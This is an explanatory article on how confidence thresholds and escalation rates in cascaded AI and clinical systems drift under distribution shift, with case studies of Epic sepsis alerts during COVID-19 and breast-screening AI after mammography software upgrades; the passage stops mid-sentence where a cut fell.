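# Drift of escalation rates and confidence thresholds when deployment inputs shift

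## Escalation tiers, confidence thresholds and the ways inputs shift

In many automated systems, a small, fast model handles every case first and gives its answer a numerical *confidence score*. If the score clears a fixed cut-off, called the *threshold*, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it passes the case to a stronger model or a human, which costs more. This step is called *escalation*. Hospital sepsis alerts, breast-screening software, Waymo's robotaxis and routers that distribute questions among language models all use some form of this arrangement.

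Developers choose the threshold on validation data, a set of past cases with known answers. Researchers call any difference between those cases and the ones the system handles in use a *distribution shift*. After a shift, a threshold of 0.90 that used to escalate four cases in ten may escalate seven, or only two. The escalation rate may also stay the same while the error rate among the cases not escalated triples. These changes are easy to overlook because nobody has touched the threshold.

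### From cheap model to strong model to human

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a full escalation chain for question answering, including medical questions. A small language model drafts an answer, which goes to the user if its confidence score is above a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, a larger model writes a new answer. A second number measures how uncertain the confidence score is, and the case goes to a human expert when that number is too high.

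In one of the four methods Fanconi and van der Schaar compared, a model gets a follow-up yes-or-no question about whether the drafted answer is correct, and the confidence score is the probability of "yes". Raw probabilities of this kind tend to bunch together near 1, so they refit them on 100 questions with known answers to bring a score of 0.9 closer to meaning nine right answers in ten. A hundred questions contain only a few confident mistakes, so there is little evidence behind the correction even before the inputs shift.

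Other designs let cases skip tiers. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025), each model except the last has two thresholds on the same score. A score between them sends the case to the next model, and a score below both removes it from the chain, so a human can receive cases directly from the first tier. Long chains seem to add little. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested chains selected from a pool of eight language models on five benchmarks. Two-model chains beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points of accuracy on average. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

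The threshold is usually found by search. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes a sweep over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 for an automated grading system. Higher thresholds escalated more grading decisions, which raised both accuracy and cost. The chosen threshold was the cheapest one that kept kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of what the large model achieved alone. With Claude models, this cut cost by 76% and median waiting time by 61%. Cross-validation (tuning on some of the data and testing on the rest) confirmed that the result owed little to luck, but it doesn't protect against a change in the kind of decisions the system has to grade.

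### What to measure

*Coverage* is the share of all cases that the cheap model keeps, or decides itself. The *escalation rate* is one minus the coverage. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the kept cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines it as the expected loss on kept cases divided by the coverage. Because of that division, selective risk can hold steady while the number of mistakes that reach users halves or doubles. It therefore helps to count *missed errors* as well, the number of wrong kept cases per 1,000 of all cases, which equals 1,000 × coverage × selective risk.

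Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The definition in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) assumes a fixed data distribution, so each curve describes one population of cases. When the population changes, the curve changes too, and a threshold chosen from the old curve may no longer give the same coverage and risk.

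A good confidence score has two properties, calibration and ranking quality. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses it for image classifiers. *Ranking quality* is how well the score orders right cases above wrong ones, whatever its scale. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

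Good ranking and good calibration don't imply each other. Halving every score preserves the ranking, but a threshold of 0.90 then escalates every case. If a model is right on 80% of cases and gives every case a score of 0.80, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which cases to escalate.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, point out that the standard metrics for systems that may decline to answer generally depend only on ranking. Franc and colleagues prove something similar: a score that orders cases correctly by risk is enough to build the best possible rule, provided the threshold is adjusted to suit the score. Ranking is therefore what matters to someone who can reset the threshold whenever the scale shifts, but if the threshold is fixed, calibration around it matters just as much.

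### The cost rule

The rule for setting the threshold goes back to work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) assigned the same loss to every misreading, a smaller loss to every rejection and none to a correct reading. Chow developed the problem further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and the result is now called Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the loss for an error to 1, so the classifier rejects a case when its highest class probability is at most one minus the loss for a rejection.

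Let *p* be the probability that the cheap model's answer is right, *E* the cost of an error and *C* the cost of an escalation.

- Keeping the case costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average.
- Escalating it costs *C*.
- Escalation is cheaper when *C* < (1 − *p*) × *E*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *C*/*E*.

If an escalation costs 1 and an error costs 10, the confidence threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. A case with a 95% chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.5 if the cheap model keeps it, so the model should keep it. A case with an 80% chance has an expected cost of 2, so the model should escalate it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, for perfectly calibrated language-model agents that hand decisions to people, only this threshold minimizes expected cost. Some medical systems score risk instead, so a high value triggers escalation, and medical papers call the threshold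 the *operating point*.

Under this rule, the scores only have to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

The calibration assumption matters because a constant bias in the scores acts like a shifted threshold, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show. If every score is 0.08 too high, a threshold of 0.90 behaves like one of 0.82. The cheap model then keeps cases with an 83% chance of being right, even though keeping each one costs 1.7 and escalating it costs 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.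 In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) write that a single global threshold assumes scores are equally well calibrated for every kind of input, which they call a strict assumption.

The derivation above also assumes that the next tier always gets the answer right, so escalating costs only *C*. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption and lets the stronger model be right with probability *q*. Escalating then costs *C* + (1 − *q*) × *E*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *C*/*E*. The threshold is still 0.90 if the next tier is always right, but falls to 0.85 if it is right 95% of the time and 0.75 if it is right 85% of the time. So when the strong model gets worse at the escalated cases, the cheap model should keep more of them, even though its own answers are no better. Shaikh's basic model also assumes that *q* is the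 same however unsure the cheap model is. That seems optimistic, since questions a small model gets wrong are often hard for a large one too.

### A thousand cases

This example uses 1,000 cases, the threshold of 0.90 and the costs of 1 and 10. In validation, the cheap model keeps 600 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, for 30 missed errors. The other 400 go to the strong model, which has its own threshold and passes 25% of the cases it receives to humans. Both thresholds stay the same in shifts A, B and C. The cost column is based on the simple rule's assumption that every escalated case ends with a correct answer, and it leaves out the extra cost of human time.

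| | Kept cases | Selective risk | Escalation rate | Missed errors | Cases reaching humans | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 600 | 5% | 40% | 30 | 100 | 700 |
| A: harder inputs, calibrated scores | 300 | 5% | 70% | 15 | 175 | 850 |
| B: overconfident scores | 800 | 15% | 20% | 120 | 50 | 1,400 |
| C: same scores, more errors | 600 | 15% | 40% | 90 | 100 | 1,300 |

Under A the inputs are harder and the confidence scores are lower to match. Fewer cases clear 0.90, so the escalation rate rises from 40% to 70% and missed errors fall by half. The rule is working as designed, but the operators have too few staff for the escalated cases. The higher rate may well also trigger an alarm about the model, even though the answers that are not escalated are as reliable as before.

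B is nearly the reverse. The scores are too high, so the cheap model keeps 800 cases and gets 120 of them wrong, four times as many as in validation. Escalations fall by half, which a manager who monitors only the workload would mistake for an improvement.

Under C, the escalation rate stays at 40% while missed errors triple from 30 to 90.

Without the cheap model, every case would go straight to the next tier, at a total cost of 1,000. Using the cheap model lowers that total under A but raises it under B and C. The increase occurs because keeping a case with a 15% chance of error costs 1.5 on average, while escalating it costs 1.

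The human column shows how escalation rates multiply across tiers. Humans receive 400 × 0.25 = 100 cases in validation and 700 × 0.25 = 175 under A, so the number of cases escalated rises by 75% at both boundaries. This assumes that the new cases are no harder for the strong model than the old ones. If they are harder and it passes on 40%, humans receive 280. The escalation rate then grows by a factor of 1.75 at the first boundary and 1.6 at the second, so the load on humans, the slowest and most expensive part of the chain, grows by a factor of 2.8. The same multiplication reduces the load under B, where humans see 50 cases, half as many as in validation, and none of the 120 wrong answers that the cheap model kept.

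### Four sources of shift

A, B and C describe what happens to the numbers. The causes fall into four groups, and the same threshold fails differently under each.

The simplest cause is a new mix of familiar cases. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes data as a weighted mixture of groups and defines subpopulation shift as a change in the weights but not in the groups themselves. Suppose the cheap model escalates 20% of routine cases and 80% of difficult ones. In shift A, the share of difficult cases rises from one-third to five-sixths, so the overall escalation rate rises from 40% to 70%, although neither the model nor any individual case has changed.

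Selective risk stays at 5% in this example only if the kept cases are equally reliable in both groups. Suppose the cheap model gets 4% of its kept routine cases wrong and 13% of its kept difficult ones. In validation, where routine cases dominate, the average is 5% and the scores look fine. After the mix changes, the average is 9%. Good overall calibration can hide this kind of difference between groups. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested on recorded human decisions, estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, and its actual accuracy was 78%. Under particular conditions, its estimate was as much as 38 points too low (for loan approvals) or 27 points too high (for toxic comments).

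A changed instrument alters the recorded input but not the underlying case, as when a different hospital prepares a slide of the same tumor. Koh and colleagues include tissue slides from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, and test models on hospitals and cameras absent from the training data. Models given standard training did substantially worse there. The effect on scores is harder to predict. An unfamiliar image might get a low score, which pushes the system toward A, or a wrong reading with a high score, which pushes it toward B. According to *ShiftGuard*, uncertainty estimates can degrade sharply under shift, so the harmless outcome isn't guaranteed.

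Both causes so far change the inputs, so they are types of what *Know When to Abstain* (2025) and much of the literature call covariate shift. The relation between input and right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, a website might tighten its rules on abusive comments while people keep posting the same comments as before. An unchanged model gives those comments the same scores and escalates the same 40%, but some of the comments it confidently passes now break the rules. This is pure shift C. No statistic computed from the inputs or the scores can reveal it, because neither has changed. Someone has to check a random selection of kept cases, an *audit sample*, against the new rules.

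A supplier may also update the model, or a team may swap in a cheaper one, without changing the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju let eight language models choose for themselves when to escalate, and estimated the accuracy level at which each one escalated half its cases. That level was 56% for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models and 81% for the larger, and it was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. The models made these choices without an outside threshold on a score, but the figures suggest that escalation behavior does not carry over from one model to another in the same family. Replacing the strong model changes *q*, and so also changes where the cheap model's threshold should be.

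These causes can occur at the same time. A hospital that buys a new scanner may well start seeing different patients and install new software in the same month.

### Why something has to move

Operators of such a system want to hold three things constant: the escalation rate, because it determines staffing; the selective risk, because it determines harm; and the threshold, because it is the value approved in the validation study. After a shift, they generally cannot hold all three constant, because the threshold determines both the escalation rate and the selective risk for a given model and population of cases.

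Under Shift A, for example, the escalation rate rises to 70% if the threshold stays at 0.90. To bring it back to 40%, the cheap model has to keep another 300 cases, all with scores below 0.90. Because the scores are still calibrated, each of those cases has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and together they add more than 30 expected errors to the existing 15. Selective risk rises from 5% to more than 7.5%. A shift can happen to leave all three quantities unchanged, for instance if it only replaces some easy cases with others, but nobody can count on that.

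According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper already solved the problem of when to reject a case, both for a fixed cost of rejection and for a cap on the rejection rate. Franc and colleagues compare three goals: lowest total cost, highest coverage at a target selective risk, and lowest selective risk at a target coverage. The best rule has the same form in all three, a cut-off on each case's risk of error. Under the cost goal, the cut-off depends only on the cost of rejection. Under the other two goals, it depends on the data distribution, so every shift calls for a new cut-off. Refitting the score or the threshold on newer or local data, without retraining the model, is called *recalibration*.

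Neither cost has changed under A, so the cost rule seems to imply keeping the threshold where it is, but this is right only while the next tier can handle 700 cases at the old cost per escalation. If humans who used to get 100 cases now get 280, each new case delays the others and an escalation costs more than 1. At a cost of 2, the threshold should fall to 0.80.

Moving the threshold also helps only to the extent that the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones. An experiment in *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) used entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, as the confidence signal. Right and wrong answers had the same near-zero entropy, so no threshold could separate them. The same can happen in Shift C. If the 90 wrong answers are spread evenly across the scores of the 600 kept cases, raising the threshold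 from 0.90 to 0.95 or 0.99 escalates more cases but leaves the error rate of the remainder at 15%.

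## Sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals in the first COVID-19 wave

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that checks electronic patient records for warning signs. Epic Systems, which supplies software for such records, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model combines a patient's demographic, laboratory, radiology and medication data into a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee in charge of such models at the University of Michigan's hospitals, says in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score reflects the percent chance of sepsis within six hours.

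Michigan alerted staff when an inpatient scored 6 or more, and many other hospitals used a threshold of 5 or 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert in two Houston emergency departments. Once a score reached 6, a pop-up interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart. Patients who scored below 6 stayed under ordinary care without an alert. These are the kept cases, and any sepsis among them is a missed error.

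### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. The data run from November 2019 to late April 2020, and day 0 falls in the week of the first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so their totals are numbers of patients flagged, and staff may have seen more pop-ups.

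For eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had between 863 and 983 alerts a day. Then they canceled elective surgery to make room for COVID-19 patients, and the number of patients in hospital (the census) fell by about a third while alerts increased. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the share of patients who would have had an alert if the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day.

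| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Share at a constant 953 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 10% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 14% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 14% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 15% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 15% |

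Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, although the number of hospitalized patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied more at the smaller ones.

### Where the extra alerts came from

At the old rate of 9.4%, a census of 6,634 would have produced about 620 alerts a day. The hospitals had 1,363, or about 740 more. Part of the difference comes from canceling planned surgeries. Patients who come in for them rarely have sepsis, so the cancellations removed mostly people who would never have triggered an alert. Using later data from Mass General Brigham, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found sepsis in 2.2% of patients admitted after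 an elective operation and in 10.0% of those admitted through the emergency department.

Sending patients home can account for at most about 330 of the 740 excess alerts. If only patients without an alert had left, the hospitals would still have had 953 alerts, and the share would have risen to about 14%. The other 410 must have come from new patients or from existing patients whose scores rose, because sending people home cannot add alerts.

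The weekly figures fit this division. In the first week after the first case, the census fell by more than 1,200 and alerts hardly changed, so the increase in the share came from the smaller census. Between days 14 and 35, the census fell by only 5% while alerts rose by 44%, and by then the patients themselves were different. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the canceled operations and to the remaining patients being sicker. Both causes are needed to explain the 21% share.

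### Alerts that may have been right

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the rise could be a version of shift A, in which the cases are harder and a well-calibrated model correctly escalates more of them. Hospitals did admit very sick people in the first wave. In a study they cite, more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in that wave went to intensive care or died.

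The other possibility is that the same score now corresponded to a lower risk of sepsis. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, use Michigan as their example of dataset shift, the usual term for distribution shift in the medical literature. They call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever could now be a symptom of COVID-19 instead of a bacterial infection.

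Three weeks into the first wave, daily alerts had risen from 953 to 1,363. That gave nurses 410 more to answer, but the count alone doesn't show whether the model was finding more sepsis. In data from before the pandemic, about one in eight of the hospitalizations that the model flagged at Michigan involved sepsis. If the same proportion held for daily alerts, about 120 of the 953 alerts and 170 of the 1,363 would have been correct, so the model would have been finding about 50 more patients a day. If all 410 additional alerts were false, the number of correct alerts would have stayed at about 120, and their share would have dropped from 12.5% to under 9%.

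Finlayson and colleagues published their letter four months before the alert counts came out, and Singh was an author of both. The counts don't establish that the alerts were spurious, and Wong and colleagues write only that dataset shift could have caused the increase. Some indirect evidence suggests that accuracy suffered. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. Dutta and colleagues tested how well the second version separated patients who would develop sepsis within eight hours from the rest, and found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A score has less to distinguish when nearly everyone on a ward is very ill. The first wave therefore probably made the model worse at ranking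 patients by risk as well as increasing its alerts, though neither source measured this directly.

Even a correct alert may not have helped much at the time. Wong and colleagues note that many hospital procedures for sepsis assume a bacterial cause, so they may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Singh said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

### Switching the alerts off

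In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. Nurses had reported that the number of alerts had become "untenable", in Singh's word, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI acted on their reports. In their checklist, Finlayson and colleagues similarly recommend that clinicians report any mismatch between a model's predictions and their own judgment. They list temporary deactivation and retraining as possible responses to an unexpected event such as a new disease. Where only the frequency of a disease has changed, they suggest recalibration.

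Pausing the alerts has the same effect as raising the threshold above the highest possible score. The escalation rate drops to zero, and the hospital loses whatever the model was catching. An earlier test gives an upper limit for that loss. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of hospitalizations. So at most a third of sepsis patients stood to lose an alert.

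The real loss was probably much smaller, because doctors had already noticed many of these patients. The first version of the model took antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected an infection and started treatment could raise the patient's score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss on data from before patients had received treatments or medical tests. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

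Pausing the alerts could still harm patients if it delays treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. They also describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. They consider that study highly prone to bias because it used billing codes to find sepsis patients and the campaign around the alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. The pause at Michigan looks defensible on this evidence, but Wong and colleagues did not compare patient outcomes before and after it, so its effect on patients is unknown.

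The hospital could also have raised the threshold. Under the cost rule for a risk score, a hospital should escalate when the risk is above *C*/*E*, the cost of an escalation divided by the cost of an error. If a score of 6 meant a 6% risk, a threshold of 6 would suit a hospital that counts a missed case as about 17 times as costly as an alert. If nurses were so busy that each alert cost twice as much, the threshold should rise to 12. This works only if the score is calibrated, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that several earlier studies had found the model's first version poorly calibrated.

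A hospital could raise the threshold until alerts returned to their old level, without considering what the score means. This would drop the lowest-scoring 30% of alerts, from 1,363 back to 953. Most of the dropped alerts would be false if the score ranks patients well, but if it ranks them no better than chance, the hospital would also lose 30% of the correct alerts, and the remaining alerts would be no more reliable than before. The second outcome was a serious possibility for the first version, whose results before treatment were weak.

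A hospital that pauses its alerts can keep calculating scores in the background, compare them with later diagnoses and decide whether to switch the alerts back on. Michigan had resumed alerts from the first version by the time it introduced the second in November 2024.

### Version 2 and local thresholds

Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can refit it to its own past patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

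The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four health systems, all of which had refitted the model. For each system, the researchers found the threshold that would flag 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
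| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version outperformed the original at every site; the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan, a difference of more than two and a half times. Michigan would miss the 60% target if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get many more alerts than it needs if it used Michigan's. Some of the spread must come from the refitting, which gives each system a slightly different model. Based on the sepsis rates and the accuracy of the alerts, Michigan has to flag about 19% of its patients to catch 60% of cases, while MetroHealth has to flag only about 5%.

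The 60% also leaves out patients whom the model can't score reliably. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of cases caught there to about 42%, and changing the threshold can't catch these patients.

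The best threshold also differs between patient groups within a single health system. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained second version of the sepsis model on 198,494 encounters without showing staff the scores. The threshold that best balanced catching sepsis against avoiding false alarms was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Scores reached at least 9 in 21% of all encounters and at least 18 in 36% of emergency admissions. If emergency admissions replace elective patients, as in spring 2020, the escalation rate rises sharply even though the software hasn't changed.

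Whether an alert counts as correct also depends on the definition of sepsis. At a threshold of 9, 11.4% of the flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model. With the same scores, the figure was 5.9% under the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis. Anyone investigating the 2020 alerts would have had to choose a definition before counting the false ones.

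Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the model on their own patients, have staff screen flagged patients at the bedside or in team meetings, and silence repeat alerts. In their simulation, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert substantially reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

Silencing may also suppress correct alerts, which a count of alerts doesn't show. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local refitting on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine near Boston, at the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, with about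 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that an early false alert often silences a later correct one. Their result comes from one health system and an unadapted model, so it may overstate the problem elsewhere, but a hospital that mutes alerts should check how many sepsis cases fall within the muted hours.

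Local validation is the best supported of these recommendations, given how much the thresholds vary. It would not have been enough in 2020, because a hospital that tested its threshold of 6 in the weeks before its first COVID-19 patient would have done so while alerts across the 24 hospitals were steady at around 900 a day.

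## Breast-screening AI after new software and new machines

The sepsis alert counts from 2020 did not show whether patients were sicker or scores had drifted upward. Breast screening allows a cleaner comparison because people examine the same images that the software scores. If the software suddenly flags three times as many women while the human readers flag about as many as before, the cause is probably a change in the images or the software rather than in the women's health.

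### Two readers and a panel

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, a breast X-ray, every three years. Two trained readers examine the images, and each recommends either no further action or *recall*, which brings the woman back for more tests. When they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, a step called *arbitration*. Some centers also arbitrate cases in which both readers recommend recall.

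Screening software gives each mammogram a risk score and recommends recall when the score reaches a threshold. It can replace the second reader, while the first reader still examines every mammogram. If neither the first reader nor the software recommends recall, the mammogram is a kept case, and no second person looks at it. A cancer among the kept cases is a missed error, which may stay hidden until the woman notices a lump or attends her next screening. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screenings an *interval cancer*.

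When the software recommends recall and the first reader doesn't, the case goes to arbitration, so each unnecessary recall by the software creates work for people. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured this extra work using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers. They replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's screening software and had 22 readers arbitrate the resulting cases. Arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of women at the center that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the center that arbitrates every recall. Total reading time still fell by 36% and 44%, because the software did one of the two ordinary reads.

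If an arbitration takes about five times as long as an ordinary read, as Warren and colleagues assume, that saving disappears once the arbitration rate has risen by about 20 percentage points, because software that replaces the second reader saves only one read per woman. The recall rates of the software and the first reader set a minimum and maximum for how often they disagree. If the software recalls 12% of women and the reader 5%, they disagree on 7% to 17% of women, depending on how often they recall the same ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes real data on such disagreement as scarce.

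More recalls do not necessarily lead to more cancers found. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software together flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 6%. The panels correctly overruled the software for thousands of healthy women, but they also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. In the cost rule, the next tier's accuracy *q* is well below 1 for these subtle cases, so lowering the software's threshold to catch more of them brings less benefit than one would expect from the software's results alone.

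### An upgrade in Aberdeen

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested the commercial product Mia on 55,916 screenings that the regional health service in Aberdeen, Scotland, carried out between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the recall threshold at 0.1117 before the study. Kheiron had calibrated the software on several types of X-ray unit, including Hologic's Lorad Selenia. Aberdeen used five units of a newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, on which nobody had evaluated Mia.

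At a threshold of 0.1117, Mia recalled 26,671 women, or 47.7%, compared with 5.0% for the human readers after arbitration. Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers that routine screening had found, but only 1.6% of the women it recalled had one of these cancers. If Mia had replaced the second reader, it would have disagreed with the first reader about at least 42% of women. At five reads per arbitration, these disagreements would have added more than two reads per woman, while replacing the second reader would have saved one.

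Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked women with cancer well above most healthy women. Only the threshold was wrong, and recalibration can fix that.

To calculate a threshold for Aberdeen, Kheiron received a validation set of 16,204 screenings from the service, only some of which were among the 55,916. It chose 0.2938, the score at which sensitivity, the share of cancers flagged, equals specificity, the share of healthy women cleared. When the researchers applied this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped suddenly at each of four X-ray units. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the unit's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8, as recorded in the image files. Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% on images from version 1.7 and 23.8% to 38.6% on images from version 1.8.

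The women screened are unlikely to have changed, because the units were upgraded at different times. One unit got the new version around September 2016 and the other three between February and May 2019, so a seasonal effect or a change in who attended would have had to reach each unit just as it was upgraded. The first reader's monthly recall rate changed little, ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and the reader's specificity was 95.1% before and 95.6% after. The upgrade evidently changed the images in a way that raised Mia's scores without making the images harder for people to read.

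The upgrade alone does not explain the original 47.7% recall rate. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 screenings came after an upgrade. Even if Mia had recalled all of those women, it would still have had to recall 36% of the women screened with version 1.7 to reach that rate. So the threshold was already far too low for Aberdeen before the upgrade, probably because of the newer X-ray model, and the upgrade added a second error.

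Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each version, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. De Vries and colleagues tested both on 45,444 screenings not used to calculate them. The recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, and Mia still flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first reader flagged 261 of them, with a recall rate of 5.4%. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which both human readers had missed or could not have seen.

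The original threshold had flagged 298 of the 303 cancers. The new thresholds missed 21 more but avoided 16,033 recalls, or about 760 for each additional cancer missed. At 132 seconds per arbitration, an average that Google's researchers took from earlier work, that is 28 hours of arbitration per cancer. Some health services might well accept that workload. But the first reader may have caught some of the 21 anyway, and a panel reviewing almost half of all mammograms would probably dismiss many correct recalls along with the false ones.

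The remaining 13% is partly a result of how Kheiron chose the threshold. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so nearly all recalls are of healthy women, and a rule that makes sensitivity and specificity equal at around 90% will recall about a tenth of the healthy women. Unlike the cost rule, this rule ignores the harm of a missed cancer and the work of an arbitration, so a center with few arbitrators could reasonably choose a higher threshold from the same data.

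### Old data in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the Google software first on past mammograms and then in working clinics. The past mammograms came from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The software recalled 6.5% of the women and found 9.3 cancers per 1,000, while the first reader recalled 5.5% and found 7.5 per 1,000.

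From November 2023 to February 2024, the software then scored mammograms from 9,266 women at 12 sites run by two London services. Readers did not see its output, so it did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had used data about eight years old to choose a threshold for each service that would catch as many cancers as possible without creating too much work.

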